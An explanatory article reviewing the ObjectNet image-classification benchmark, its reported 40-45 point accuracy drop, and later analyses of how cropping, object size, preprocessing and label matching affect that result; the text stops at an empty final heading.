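# How much of the ObjectNet accuracy drop comes from cropping, object size and label matching

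## What is ObjectNet, and how large was the reported drop?

ObjectNet is a set of 50,000 photographs of household objects for testing image classifiers, programs that sort photos into a fixed list of categories. It was created by a team from MIT and IBM. Crowd workers took the photos in their own homes, turning each object to an assigned angle in an assigned room, so a chair may lie on its side in a bedroom with the camera above it. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) reported in *ObjectNet* that classifiers that did well on ImageNet, the standard dataset for this task, were 40-45 percentage points less accurate on these photos. They attributed the drop to the unusual poses, viewpoints and backgrounds. Other researchers have since argued that part of it comes from the way the team ran the test.

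### What a classifier puts out, and how researchers score it

The full ImageNet dataset has over 14 million hand-labelled images in more than 20,000 categories, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of how researchers test vision models. Most research uses a smaller version, originally created for an annual contest, that has 1,000 categories and fixed sets of images for training and testing. A reported score such as "78% on ImageNet" refers to this smaller version.

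Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 contest by a wide margin. Its last layer computes a score z for each of the 1,000 classes, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_1000)]

This kind of classifier assigns probabilities that always add up to one, so it ranks all 1,000 names whether the photo contains one object from the list, several, or none. Its output doesn't indicate where in the photo an object is.

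Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label comes first in the ranking. Top-5 accuracy is the share whose correct label is anywhere among the first five, and it exists because of the way ImageNet came by its labels. With more than a million images, labelling every object in every photo would have cost too much, so each image carries one label only, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, explained. If a photo shows a banana next to a mug, the classifier has no means of knowing which of the two the label names. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses. In their notation, d_ij is 0 if guess j for image i matches the label and 1 if it does not, and the error over N images is

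error = (1/N) × Σ_i min_j d_ij

so that one match among the five is enough. Accuracy is one minus the error.

Allowing five guesses instead of one raises accuracy considerably. AlexNet's published error rates on the 2010 contest images correspond to 62.5% top-1 and 83.0% top-5 accuracy. ResNet-152, a much deeper network that features heavily in work on ObjectNet, reaches 78.3% and 94.0%, according to the *resnet152* documentation page for PyTorch, a widely used software library.

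### The centre crop

These networks take inputs of a fixed size, but photos vary in size. The usual solution is the centre crop, which *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) describes as resizing the photo, keeping its proportions, until the shorter side has a set length, then cutting a square from the middle. For ResNet-152 with its original weights, PyTorch resizes the shorter side to 256 pixels and cuts a square of 224 by 224 pixels. It then rescales the colour values, which doesn't change what is in the frame.

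Resizing shrinks a photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to about 341 by 256. Cropping then keeps the central 224 by 224 pixels, or about 57% of the picture's area. A mug that was 600 pixels wide in the original photo is 51 pixels wide when it reaches the network, and a mug in the outermost sixth of the frame, left or right, is cropped out.

The procedure relies on photographers' tendency to put the main subject in the middle of the image. Barbu and colleagues describe the objects in ObjectNet as mostly centred too, so the crop should rarely cut one out entirely. Cropping doesn't help with small objects, even when they are centred.

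The 256 and 224 pixel sizes are also only one convention among several. PNASNet-5-Large, the most recent network in the original ObjectNet test, takes a square of 331 pixels, according to Touvron and colleagues. The instructions for a later public competition on the dataset, ObjectNet Challenge's *Creating your Docker image from the PyTorch template*, give 299 pixels for Inception-v3. AlexNet's inventors cut five patches from each test image, added their mirror images, and averaged the ten predictions. Barbu and colleagues do not describe how they prepared the photos for their six models, and their code was still not public when Borji (2020) set out to repeat the test in *ObjectNet Dataset*. Borji could only run a separate pipeline and compare the results, and later attempts to correct the 2019 figures are somewhat harder to interpret for the same reason.

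### How the team built the dataset

Most image datasets use photos that people chose to share online, which leave out many of the angles and places in which objects occur. A classifier can then do well by relying on an object's usual setting. MIT News' *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world’s best computer vision models* gives the example of plates stacked in the kitchen. Barbu and colleagues wanted a dataset with experimental controls. They would assign the background, rotation and viewpoint at random so that a classifier could not use any of them to identify the object.

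The ObjectNet team hired workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, at about $10 an hour. A phone app offered each worker ten kinds of object, and the worker picked one they had nearby or asked for ten more. The app offered a class less often as the team collected more photos of it, so that the most common objects wouldn't dominate the dataset. It described each object in one to four words. Apart from rough sketches for forks and spoons, it showed no pictures, because examples would have steered workers towards typical objects.

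The app then displayed a rectangular block with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and an animation that turned the block from its normal position into the target pose. The worker posed the real object to match, with the block still visible over the camera image as a guide. Each assignment combined three things:

- one of 4 rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom);
- one of 3 viewpoints (from the top, at 45 degrees, or from the side);
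- one of 50 rotations, which the team spread evenly over a sphere before moving those close to the equator or the poles onto them.

Workers could match a rotation to within about 20 degrees. The scheme has 600 possible combinations, and the average class has about 160 photos, so an average class can cover little more than a quarter of them. Some objects are hard to balance on a corner, and Barbu and colleagues warn that the true distribution of rotations is more skewed than the one they asked for.

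The ObjectNet team started with a list of 420 common household objects. It removed 55 for reasons such as being hard for workers to move, unsafe to handle or confusing, and another 52, such as golf clubs, because too few people owned them. Of the remaining 313 classes, 113 have a counterpart among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, including plunger, safety pin and French press. Only these 113 allow a direct comparison, because an ImageNet classifier has no label for the other 200.

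5,982 workers submitted 95,824 photos, and the team kept 50,000. Many workers who lacked an object photographed a picture of it on a screen. The team removed these photos, 23% of the submissions, because models recognize the objects in them very easily. It also excluded workers who shared a central workplace (20%), since their photos would have repeated the same backgrounds. Another 10% showed the wrong background, a face or private information. Checkers were told to reject a photo only if it clearly broke the rules, so that they wouldn't filter out images that are hard for people. Borji later checked the overlapping classes by hand and still found photos with wrong labels, including a supposed pillow and a supposed skirt.

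The workers had no instructions about where in the room to put the object or how tidy the surroundings should be, so clutter, meaning other objects in the shot, was left to chance. Barbu and colleagues call many of the backgrounds "not particularly cluttered", while the university's press office wrote of "clutter-strewn rooms". A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, listed occlusion and clutter as important kinds of variation that the design did not control. This was a fair complaint about a test that scores a single label per photo, and much of the later argument is about this problem.

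Unusually, ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using the images to adjust a model's parameters. The team reasoned that training and test images from the same collection share regularities that a large model can pick up but a person would not notice. Each image has a thin red border marking it as test material, so anyone who finds one in training data can trace it by reverse image search and remove it. Testers have to strip the border before they run a model.

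Barbu and colleagues say the border is one pixel wide, but it is two pixels wide in the released files, according to Hugging Face's *ObjectNet*, a hosted copy of the dataset. The code for the ObjectNet Challenge trims two pixels. Trimming only one would leave a red line around every photo. This would not affect the ResNet-152 test, because its centre crop discards at least 16 pixels on each side, but a method that uses the whole frame would feed the line to the model.

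### The 2019 result

Barbu and colleagues tested six classifiers, choosing strong performers from different years. The two newest, both from 2018, were PNASNet-5L (the large network with the 331-pixel input) and NASNet-A. The others were Inception-v4 from 2017, ResNet-152 from 2016, VGG-19 from 2014 and AlexNet from 2012. All six were trained only on ImageNet. The paper calls them "object detectors", which is misleading because a detector usually draws a box around each object as well as naming it, and these models only name objects.

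The team scored every model on ObjectNet and ImageNet photos from the 113 classes the datasets share. These classes turned out to be slightly harder than the average ImageNet class, so comparing ObjectNet scores with the usual 1,000-class figures would have exaggerated the gap a little. Both top-1 and top-5 accuracy were 40-45 points lower on ObjectNet. Models that were better on ImageNet were also better on ObjectNet, but the gap between the two scores had not narrowed over six years of progress.

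The team printed an exact ObjectNet score for only one unmodified model, ResNet-152, which got 29% top-1 accuracy. In a preliminary trial, seven annotators who were asked which objects were present in a scene reached about 95%. Their task was looser than the classifiers' because they could name several things in their own words, so the two scores do not measure quite the same ability. Still, the trial makes it unlikely that most of the photos are unrecognisable.

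Sampling error explains almost none of a gap this large. Borji counted 18,574 photos in the overlapping classes, between 55 and 284 per class. If we treat them as independent draws, the standard error on a score of 29% is about a third of a percentage point. Any large error in the 2019 figure must therefore be systematic.

Barbu and colleagues report a "40-45% drop", which could mean a difference between two accuracies or a share of the original accuracy. MIT News confirms the first meaning by writing "percentage points", and ResNet-152's score supports it. If the model's 29% on ObjectNet were what remained after a relative loss of 40-45%, it would have started from only 48-53% on ImageNet, far below the 78.3% it reaches over all 1,000 classes. A drop of 40-45 points implies a starting accuracy of 69-74%, which is about right for classes slightly harder than average.

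ResNet-152's top-1 accuracy fell from 69-74% to 29%, which means it lost about six in ten of its correct answers. The same fall in points is a smaller relative loss in top-5 accuracy, because the starting level is higher. MIT News gives a decline from a high of 97% on ImageNet to 50-55% on ObjectNet, a relative loss of 43-48%. These must be top-5 figures, because PNASNet-5-Large, the best of the six models, has an ImageNet accuracy of about 83% top-1 and about 96% top-5. Both "29%" and "50-55%" circulate as the accuracy of good classifiers on ObjectNet, and they are consistent because the first is top-1 and the second is top-5.

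### What later researchers questioned

Three features of the test procedure may have contributed to the reported drop. The first is cropping. Borji objected that the models were given whole scenes containing several objects, although they had been trained to name only one. The second is apparent object size. Touvron and colleagues calculated that, with standard image preprocessing, an object appears on average only about 80% as large at test time as it did in training, and objects that take up little of an ObjectNet photo have few pixels to begin with. The third is the label mapping, which specifies the ImageNet names that count as correct for each ObjectNet class. If it is too strict, sensible answers are marked as errors.

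## Does the original evidence show that pose, viewpoint and background caused the drop?

Barbu and colleagues gave three reasons for attributing the drop to pose, viewpoint and background. ResNet-152's accuracy on ObjectNet varied with each of these factors, and choosing favourable settings recovered most of its ImageNet accuracy. Retraining part of the network on ObjectNet photos helped only a little, which suggested that the photos differed from ImageNet's in more than superficial ways. The photos also seemed easy in other respects, since the objects were centred and mostly unobstructed.

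Random assignment is a strength of the design because it helps explain differences within ObjectNet. If a model recognises mugs better in kitchens than in bedrooms, the room, or something that comes with it, is probably the reason. But the 40-45 point gap is between two datasets, which also differ in their photographers, cameras, homes and the distance from camera to object. The team had labels for pose, viewpoint and room only for ObjectNet, so it could not calculate how much the gap would shrink if the two datasets matched on these properties.

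### The gaps between the best and worst settings

The team broke down ResNet-152's top-1 accuracy on the overlapping classes by background, rotation and viewpoint. The gap between the best and worst settings was 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint.

To get the background figure, the team calculated the model's accuracy for each class in each of the four rooms. It then ranked the rooms from best to worst within each class and averaged the accuracies at each rank across classes, so one average covers every class's best room, another every class's second-best, and so on. The best room might be the kitchen for plates and the bedroom for pillows. Ranking within each class is sensible because a simple average over all kitchen photos would mix plates in their usual place with pillows in an unusual one, and the two effects could cancel out.

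Ranking produces a gap even if the room makes no difference. If four people each toss a coin 41 times, one of them will nearly always get more heads than the others. Averaging over 113 classes doesn't remove this gap, because the ranking puts the highest result in the same column every time. Each class would need many photos per setting for a model unaffected by these settings to show the "fairly uniform distribution" that Barbu and colleagues predicted.

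They did not estimate how large a gap chance would produce. The following rough calculation is not theirs. Borji's later *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) gives an average of about 164 photos per overlapping class, or 41 per room. Suppose the room has no effect and the model is right 29% of the time everywhere. The standard error of its accuracy in one room is then

√(0.29 × 0.71 / 41) ≈ 0.071, or about 7 points.

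Sampling error alone would make the highest and lowest of four independent, normally distributed values differ by about 2.06 standard errors on average. That is 15 points here, the same as the reported gap for background. For the three viewpoints, with 55 photos each, the standard error is about 6 points and the expected difference is 1.69 standard errors, or about 10 points, compared with a reported gap of 15.

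These figures are somewhat too high, because accuracy varies a lot between classes. ResNet-152 got 60-80% on plungers, safety pins and drills, but under 5% on French presses, pitchers and plates. Accuracies close to zero vary less from sample to sample. If class accuracies have a standard deviation of 20 points, chance would produce a gap of about 13 points for rooms and 9 for viewpoints. Chance produces larger gaps in small classes. A class with only 55 photos has about 14 per room, and at 29% accuracy its expected gap is 25 points.

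Viewpoint and room may still have real effects. The square of a measured gap is roughly the square of the real gap plus the square of the gap expected by chance, so a measured gap of 15 points is compatible with a real gap of 11 or 12 points between viewpoints and 3 to 8 points between rooms. The published gaps appear to be rounded, so these estimates are rough. They suggest that viewpoint has a real effect, but the evidence that the room matters is weak.

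The 20-point gap for rotation is harder to interpret. With 50 rotations, an average class has about three photos of each. Ranking 50 groups of three would give a gap of well over 50 points by chance, since the model would get every photo right in some groups and every photo wrong in many others. The team must therefore have merged rotations into larger groups or compared less extreme ones, but it doesn't say which. With five equal groups, chance would produce a gap of about 18 points, and with six about 22. The team did warn that some classes lack some rotations, so the last bars of its rotation chart are based on few images per class.

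The team could have solved this problem by ranking the settings on one half of each class's photos and measuring accuracy on the other half. Luck in the first half doesn't carry over to the second, so any gap that remained would be real. Every ObjectNet photo comes with its assigned settings, so other researchers could still run this test.

### Restoring accuracy by choosing the better settings

Barbu and colleagues' boldest claim is that accuracy is "mostly restored" to the ImageNet level when they keep only the better-performing settings. One reviewer of the paper called this result crucial because it seemed to rule out other main causes of the drop, such as lighting. However, the team did not report the restored accuracy, how many settings it kept or how many photos remained.

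The published accuracy gaps for pose, viewpoint and background may be too small to explain the whole drop. Each gap is the difference between the worst setting and the best, whereas ResNet-152's 29% accuracy is an average over all settings. Moving from the average to the best setting would gain roughly half of each gap, or about 25 points for the three properties together. That would bring ResNet-152 to 54%, well short of the 69-74% implied by the headline drop. The combined gain could be larger if the three effects reinforce each other.

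Choosing rotations by the model's results could also account for much of the improvement. Suppose again that pose has no effect, that each rotation has three photos per class, and that the model gets 29% of them right. Keeping the better half of the rotations raises accuracy on the remaining photos to about 49%, and keeping the best ten out of 50 raises it to 71%, which is the ImageNet level. Differences between classes would lower both figures. Still, when each rotation has so few photos, choosing the rotations on which a model did well is much like choosing the photos it got right. The team also could not have used only the single best combination of room, viewpoint and rotation, because most classes have no photo for a given combination.

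In its reply to the reviewers, the team instead wrote that it had selected images with ImageNet's biases and that accuracy on them reached the human level. This would be a much better test if the team chose the typical settings in advance, for instance by keeping only upright chairs in living rooms, because the choice would not depend on the model's answers. But the published paper describes choosing "better-performing conditions", which means selecting by results. The reply also makes a stronger claim than the paper, since people scored about 95% in the team's preliminary trial and ResNet-152's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is far lower.

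### Evidence about pose from other datasets

Better evidence that pose matters comes from experiments that changed the pose and kept the rest of the image simple. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) reports that networks lost between 14.5 and 45 points when objects were in unusual poses. Accuracy fell as the rotation angle grew and was lowest at 90 degrees. In another experiment, against a plain grey background, accuracy fell by 24.5 to 78.2 points when objects were both rotated around all three axes and changed in scale. Clutter can't explain these losses, although the second range reflects changes in size as well as pose.

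Training on rotated images fixes only part of this weakness. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) reports that networks trained this way cope well when the picture itself is rotated, but still struggle when the object turns in depth and shows a different side. Which rotations are hard also depends on the object. A jellyfish or a parachute can be hard to recognise even when it is only rotated within the picture. This supports the team's decision to analyse each class separately, but not the ranking.

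*Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a large collection of 3D objects, includes a similar test of CLIP, a type of model that matches images with written names. The researchers rendered each object from 12 random orientations on a plain background. Accuracy on a random view was much lower than the share of objects that a model recognised in at least one view. Like the earlier test, this one picks the best result after the fact, but only the orientation changes between views of the same object. If a model gets one view right and another wrong, the orientation must be responsible. The test therefore shows that CLIP models are sensitive to orientation, but it exaggerates how much an unusual pose lowers accuracy, because recognising an object in at least one of 12 views is easier than recognising it in a normal upright view.

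Photos with more ordinary variation in viewpoint produce much smaller losses. *Progress and limitations* also reports that accuracy was on average 5.2 points lower on CO3D, a dataset that shows objects from various sides, than on ImageNetV2, a newer test set built to imitate ImageNet. ObjectNet's poses are more extreme, so their effect could well be larger, but none of these experiments measures it.

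### Retraining the last layer

The team's second argument was that the controlled properties, rather than other peculiarities of the photos, make ObjectNet difficult. If ObjectNet only looked different from ImageNet, for instance because of the phone cameras, a network should adapt after seeing a few examples. To test this, the team made a one-time exception to its ban on training with ObjectNet and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152.

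All the earlier layers stayed as they were. They turn a photo into a list of numbers x, called features, and the last layer computes the score for class k as

z_k = w_k · x + b_k

where w_k is a list of weights and b_k a constant. Retraining changed only the weights and constants.

| Photos per class used for retraining | Top-1 accuracy, overlapping classes | Top-1 accuracy, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
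| None | 29% | not reported |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

Barbu and colleagues considered these gains small compared with those in a survey by Kornblith and colleagues, where training on eight images per class had added about 37 points on 11 other datasets. The comparison is not quite fair for the 113 overlapping classes. ResNet-152 had already learned those classes from ImageNet, with about a thousand images or more for each, while the 11 datasets mostly required the network to learn new classes, so it had more to gain. Barbu and colleagues called the overlapping classes an easier condition. Prior training should indeed make the final accuracy higher, but it also leaves less room for improvement.

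A gain of 21 points is about half of the original gap. The new layer may have adapted to odd poses or phone photos, or it may have learned which objects ObjectNet's labels cover. If it had only 113 outputs, it also had 887 fewer wrong answers to choose from.

The result for all 313 classes is more convincing. An accuracy of only 31% after training on 64 photos per class suggests that the features of ResNet-152 don't distinguish these objects well in these photos. The cause could be pose, if the features of an upside-down mug don't resemble those of other mugs. It could also be size and clutter, if the features mostly describe the laptop next to an upright mug that is only 51 pixels wide. In either case, new weights in the last layer can't restore information that the earlier layers have lost, so the experiment can't separate pose from clutter or small size. Repeating it with photos cropped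 to the object would have helped, because a much larger gain on those photos would have pointed to clutter and size.

The team told the reviewers that accuracy rose by about 2 points with each doubling of the training photos, and concluded that more data alone would not fix the problem. That conclusion is too broad, because the extra data in this experiment could change only one layer of the network.

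### What the design left uncontrolled

The third argument is that pose, viewpoint and background are the obvious remaining explanation if the objects are centred, rarely hidden and often in tidy surroundings. However, Barbu and colleagues described the photos this way without reporting how many contained other objects, how often something covered part of the target, or how much of the frame the target filled. *Contemplating real-world object classification* describes the photos as more cluttered than ImageNet's.

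Clutter and object size can also affect how accuracy differs between settings. The label "bedroom" covers both a mug on a plain bedsheet and a mug on a crowded dresser, so a difference between rooms may partly reflect how cluttered they are. A photo from above has the floor or a tabletop behind the object, while one from the side may take in half the room. Turning a spatula so that its end faces the camera makes it look unusual, but also makes it cover far fewer pixels. Random assignment shows that the setting matters, but not which of its effects on the image lowers accuracy.

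Workers had no instructions on how to keep an object in an awkward position, and some held it in place by hand. One reviewer of the paper by Barbu and colleagues objected that the rotations therefore introduced new biases, and that the design lacked controls for occlusion and clutter. The team conceded both points in its reply and promised to deal with occlusion and clutter in the next version of the dataset. It also argued that removing more biases would probably have lowered accuracy further. That may be right, but it doesn't answer the objection, because it doesn't show how many of the model's errors were caused by clutter already in the photos.

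Three years later, the new version was still being designed. Mayo, Lu and colleagues wrote in *Growing ObjectNet* (2022) that it would focus on occlusion. They reported that in preliminary experiments, models adapted fairly easily to artificial obstructions but not to real ones.

Members of the team later removed clutter in an experiment that measured how long people need to see an image before they can recognise the object (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023, *How hard are computer vision datasets?*). They cropped photos from 50 classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share to a square around the object, so that people would not have to search for it. Models still did worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, while people did about equally well on both. Clutter is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. The same researchers list finding an object against a cluttered background and recognising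 it as separate difficulties, a distinction that the 2019 analysis did not make.

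## How much accuracy returns when the object is cropped out?

Ali Borji, a computer vision researcher, tested how much the rest of the scene had hurt the networks' accuracy. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in every ObjectNet photo from the overlapping classes and gave the networks only the part inside it. Accuracy rose for every network, by 10-15 points over the scores that Barbu and colleagues had published and by 20-30 points over Borji's own runs on whole photos. A later test on other networks, with a standard centre crop for the whole photos, found a rise of only 4-7 points in top-1 accuracy. Much of the 20-30 point rise is probably due to a weak baseline.

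### The objection to testing on whole scenes

Borji objected that Barbu and colleagues had not distinguished recognising an object from detecting it in a scene. Researchers score detection by mean average precision, which also depends on where the model places its bounding boxes. ImageNet classifiers learn mostly from photos of a single object close up. If a classifier labels a photo of a mug beside a laptop "laptop", the ObjectNet score counts this as a failure to recognise the mug.

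Top-5 accuracy only reduces the problem. Borji points out in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, the conference version of the study, that all five guesses can be objects in the photo without any of them matching the label. A fairer score would accept the name of any object in view, but that would require a list of the objects in every photo, which ObjectNet doesn't have.

Borji writes in the preprint that ObjectNet photos appear to contain more objects than ImageNet photos, but had not counted the objects and acknowledged that a fair number of ImageNet photos also contain several. The main evidence for the objection is therefore the change in accuracy when the photos are cropped to the object's bounding box.

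According to Borji, one can match the model to the task either by running detectors on whole scenes or by giving recognition networks one object at a time. The 2020 study gave the networks single objects. *Complementary datasets to COCO* (2022) later used detectors, turning part of ObjectNet into a detection test with 29 categories that also occur in COCO, a standard detection dataset. Detection scores don't convert into points of classification accuracy, so only the box experiment is relevant to the 40-45 point drop.

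### What Borji measured

Each of the 18,574 photos got one box. Where several objects of the same class stood together, such as chairs around a table, Borji tried to fit them all into the box, so some boxes still contain other things. Borji then ran six networks with PyTorch's pretrained weights: AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet, ResNet-152, Inception-v3 and MNASNet. AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 were also in the original test, so their scores could be compared directly with the published ones.

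Borji did not use test-time augmentation, such as AlexNet's averaging over ten patches of each image. Borji also did not have the original team's code, and so ran the six networks on whole photos as well as on the cropped boxes. The study therefore has two baselines, the published scores and Borji's own scores on whole photos.

Both versions of the study present the main results as charts and ranges. One exact figure is ResNet-152's top-5 accuracy on box crops, 61.5%. AlexNet, an older network, did poorly even on box crops, averaging 14.0% top-1 and 30.3% top-5 across 26 classes in an interim run saved with the code in Borji's *ObjectNet Reanalysis and Annotations* (2020). Its first guess was right for 44.3% of the bananas but none of the 132 benches. These classes come mostly from the start of the alphabet, and one had only three boxed photos at that point, so the averages may differ from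 those for all 113 classes.

Borji's best-known example is the banana class, where accuracy rose from 26.88% on whole photos to 70.3% on boxes. Borji doesn't specify the network or the metric. AlexNet's interim scores on boxed bananas are lower (44.3% top-1 and 62.6% top-5), so the 70.3% must come from a stronger network or an average over several. With 235 banana photos, chance can't explain a rise of 43 points. But Borji picked the class to illustrate the benefit of boxes, and its rise is well above the average for all classes.

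Nearly all the networks did better on safety pins than on any other class, with or without the box. Borji looked at the photos and found that they typically show a single pin, often held up by a person, perhaps at about the same distance from the camera each time. Such a photo already resembles a close-up of one object without being cropped. The contrast with bananas fits Borji's explanation, although pins and bananas also differ in shape and in how much their appearance changes as they turn.

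### Why the gain doubles in one of the comparisons

The two results subtract different baselines from the same box accuracy. ResNet-152 got 29% top-1 accuracy in the original test, so a rise of 10-15 points puts its accuracy on boxes at 39-44%. If that is also 20-30 points above Borji's own result for whole photos, that result was between 9% and 24%. These figures are approximate because the published ranges cover several networks, but Borji's whole-photo score for ResNet-152 must have been well below the 29% that Barbu and colleagues got on the same kind of input.

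Borji calls it fair to compare whole photos with cropped ones using the same code, because only the input changes. That is sound in principle, since a comparison with the published scores mixes the effect of cropping with every other difference between the two teams' methods. However, the same-code comparison is only informative if the code handles whole photos properly. If it doesn't, the measured gain from cropping also includes accuracy that the code had lost by mishandling the whole photos.

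Borji suggested that the original team may have used test-time augmentation, which would have raised its scores. The effect seems too small to explain the difference between the two whole-photo results for ResNet-152, which is at least 5 points and perhaps as much as 20. AlexNet's inventors reported that testing on ten patches of each image raised top-1 accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points.

The resizing step is a more likely cause. In the script for a related experiment, on noisy and blurred images, *ObjectNet Reanalysis and Annotations* has three options for preparing a photo:

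- "Box" cuts out the box and stretches or squeezes it to 224 by 224 pixels.
- "Full" squeezes the entire photo to 224 by 224 pixels, whatever its proportions.
- "Crop" takes the central 224 by 224 pixels without shrinking the photo first.

None of these options is the standard centre crop. The "Crop" option would keep less than half a percent of a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photo, perhaps only part of a mug's handle. The "Full" option keeps the whole photo but distorts it. A mug that measures 600 by 600 pixels in the photo becomes 34 pixels wide and 45 tall, a quarter narrower than it should look. After a standard centre crop, it would be 51 by 51 pixels. Squeezing therefore gives the network 43% fewer pixels of the mug and more of the surrounding room. Its one advantage is that it never cuts off an object near the edge, which matters little because most ObjectNet objects are close to the centre.

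Borji may or may not have prepared the photos for the main test in the same way. The conference paper confirms the resizing to 224 by 224 pixels only for the experiment with noise and blur. The names of the saved result files suggest that the main test used it too, because each network has one file for boxes, one marked "Full" and one marked "Crop", and the paper describes its baseline as the full image. A distorted baseline could therefore explain the low scores, and anyone with the dataset could check this by running ResNet-152 on the same photos with a standard centre crop.

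Squeezing may also have lowered accuracy on the boxes. A box around an upright broom can be several times as tall as it is wide, and squeezing it into a square makes the broom look far too thick. Padding the box to a square would avoid this. These networks might therefore be more accurate on boxed objects than Borji found.

### The same boxes with Big Transfer models

The Big Transfer (BiT) paper repeated the comparison with Borji's boxes. BiT is a family of Google networks based on the ResNet design. Its three versions differ in their initial training data. BiT-S learned from the 1,000-class ImageNet, BiT-M from the full ImageNet and BiT-L from JFT-300M, Google's private collection of about 300 million images. Each version comes in five sizes, from R50x1, with 50 layers of normal width, to R152x4, with 152 layers four times as wide. The whole photos were prepared in the usual way, by resizing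 the shorter side to 512 pixels and keeping a central 480-pixel square.

| Model | Top-1, whole photo | Top-1, box crop | Top-5, whole photo | Top-5, box crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-S, R50x1 | 30.8% | 35.1% | 51.8% | 58.7% |
| BiT-S, R152x4 | 36.0% | 41.6% | 57.0% | 64.4% |
| BiT-M, R50x1 | 35.0% | 41.6% | 56.4% | 64.9% |
| BiT-M, R152x4 | 47.0% | 52.8% | 69.0% | 76.0% |
| BiT-L, R50x1 | 37.6% | 42.5% | 59.5% | 66.0% |
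| BiT-L, R152x4 | 58.7% | 63.8% | 80.0% | 85.1% |

Cropping photos to the object's box raised top-1 accuracy by 4.3 to 6.9 points and top-5 accuracy by 5.1 to 8.5 points in 14 of the 15 models. The exception is the BiT-L version of R101x1, a 101-layer network of normal width, whose top-1 accuracy appears to fall by 5.5 points. This looks like a copying error, because its published scores on whole photos (54.6% top-1 and 75.6% top-5) are identical to those of R101x3, a network three times as wide, while its scores on cropped photos are much lower than R101x3's.

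The BiT results suggest that the problem in Borji's results is the whole-photo baseline. The two studies nearly agree on boxes, where ResNet-152 got 61.5% top-5 accuracy in Borji's test and the BiT-S version of R101x1, also trained only on ImageNet, got 61.1%. On whole photos, R101x1 got 54.2%, but ResNet-152 got only 32-42% if the boxes raised its top-5 accuracy by 20-30 points. The original ObjectNet test fits the BiT results well, since ResNet-152's top-1 accuracy of 29% is close to the 30.8% and 32.2% of the two smallest BiT-S models.

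The correction for the 2019 networks could well be larger than 4-7 points, because BiT models receive a larger input. With the whole photo, the mug from the earlier example is about 102 pixels wide in a BiT model's input, twice its width in ResNet-152's. If small objects are part of the problem, the larger input already solves some of it without a box, so boxes could help networks with a 224-pixel input more. Borji's comparison with the published scores suggests a gain of 10-15 points, though it combines two sets of code. Boxes therefore plausibly recover about 5 to 15 points of the original 40-45 point drop.

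More training data raised accuracy much more than cropping to the object did. For R152x4, going from BiT-S to BiT-L raised top-1 accuracy on whole photos by 22.7 points, about four times the gain from cropping. The two gains seem largely independent, since cropping added 5.6 points for the S version and 5.1 for the L version. The extra data therefore did little to help the network handle whatever cropping removes.

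Papers With Code 2 has a separate leaderboard for images cropped to the object, *Image Classification on ObjectNet (Bounding Box)*. BiT-L ranks first with a top-5 accuracy of 85.1%, and BiT-M ranks second with 76%. Both scores are for the R152x4 network. Comparing them with another model's results on whole photos would give BiT an advantage of 5 to 7 points from cropping alone.

### Do at least 15 points of the gap remain?

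Borji concludes in the preprint that using boxes would still leave a gap of at least 15 points between ImageNet and ObjectNet. Borji inferred this figure rather than measuring it, reasoning that boxes would also improve the results from the original team's code by around 30 points at best, which would still leave the published scores below the ImageNet level.

Subtracting a 30-point gain from a gap of 40-45 points leaves 10-15 points, so under this assumption at most 15 would remain, not "at least 15". Borji also considers a gain of 25 points, which would leave 15-20.

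The assumed gain is a bigger problem than the subtraction, because Borji found a rise of 20-30 points from a low baseline and then added it to a higher one. If Borji's code lost accuracy by squeezing whole photos and the original team's code did not, cropping to the box would recover that loss only in Borji's results. A 30-point gain would give ResNet-152 59% top-1 accuracy on boxes, but the BiT-S version of R152x4, a much wider network with a larger input, reached only 41.6%.

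The gap that Borji did measure is larger. In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji plots the box results over the original ones and marks a remaining drop of 25-35 points, which is the original 40-45 points less the 10-15 recovered.

For BiT, the gap can be estimated from accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. R152x4 gets about 80% there in its S version and 87.8% in its L version, roughly 39 and 24 points above its top-1 accuracy on boxes. Both gaps are slightly too large because the overlapping classes are a little harder than the average ImageNet class. Borji is right that ObjectNet stays difficult even with boxes, and the evidence is stronger than the 15-point figure suggests.

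Borji's notes from drawing the boxes suggest why some objects remain hard to recognise after cropping. Hands often cover part of the object, some photos are too dark, and some objects look unlike typical members of their class. A few, such as a container of pet food, are recognisable only from the writing on them. Some pairs of classes, such as padlocks and combination locks, are also easy to confuse.

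### Boxes under noise and attack

Borji also tested whether cropping to the object's box makes networks more robust to distortion. The test used ten photos from each overlapping class, 1,130 in all, and applied 14 kinds of distortion, including fog, motion blur and JPEG compression, at three levels of severity. VGG-19, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152 were all more accurate on distorted boxes than on distorted whole photos.

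The other test used the fast gradient sign method, a simple adversarial attack that changes every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, L is the network's error, and ε is the budget, the most any pixel value can change. At the smaller budget, ResNet-152 still had a top-1 accuracy of 2.39% on whole photos and 10.62% on boxes. If Borji used the same 1,130 photos, those accuracies equal 27 and 120 correct answers.

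After the attack, ResNet-152 was 4.4 times as accurate on boxes as on whole photos. Borji's ranges imply that it was already about 2 to 4 times as accurate on boxes before the attack. Accuracy after an attack is roughly the accuracy before it multiplied by the share of correct answers that survive, so the higher starting accuracy could explain much of the difference, perhaps nearly all of it. The difference therefore doesn't show that boxes protect a network. Comparing the share of surviving answers would be a better test, both here and in the experiment with noise and blur.

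### Is a box crop a fair test?

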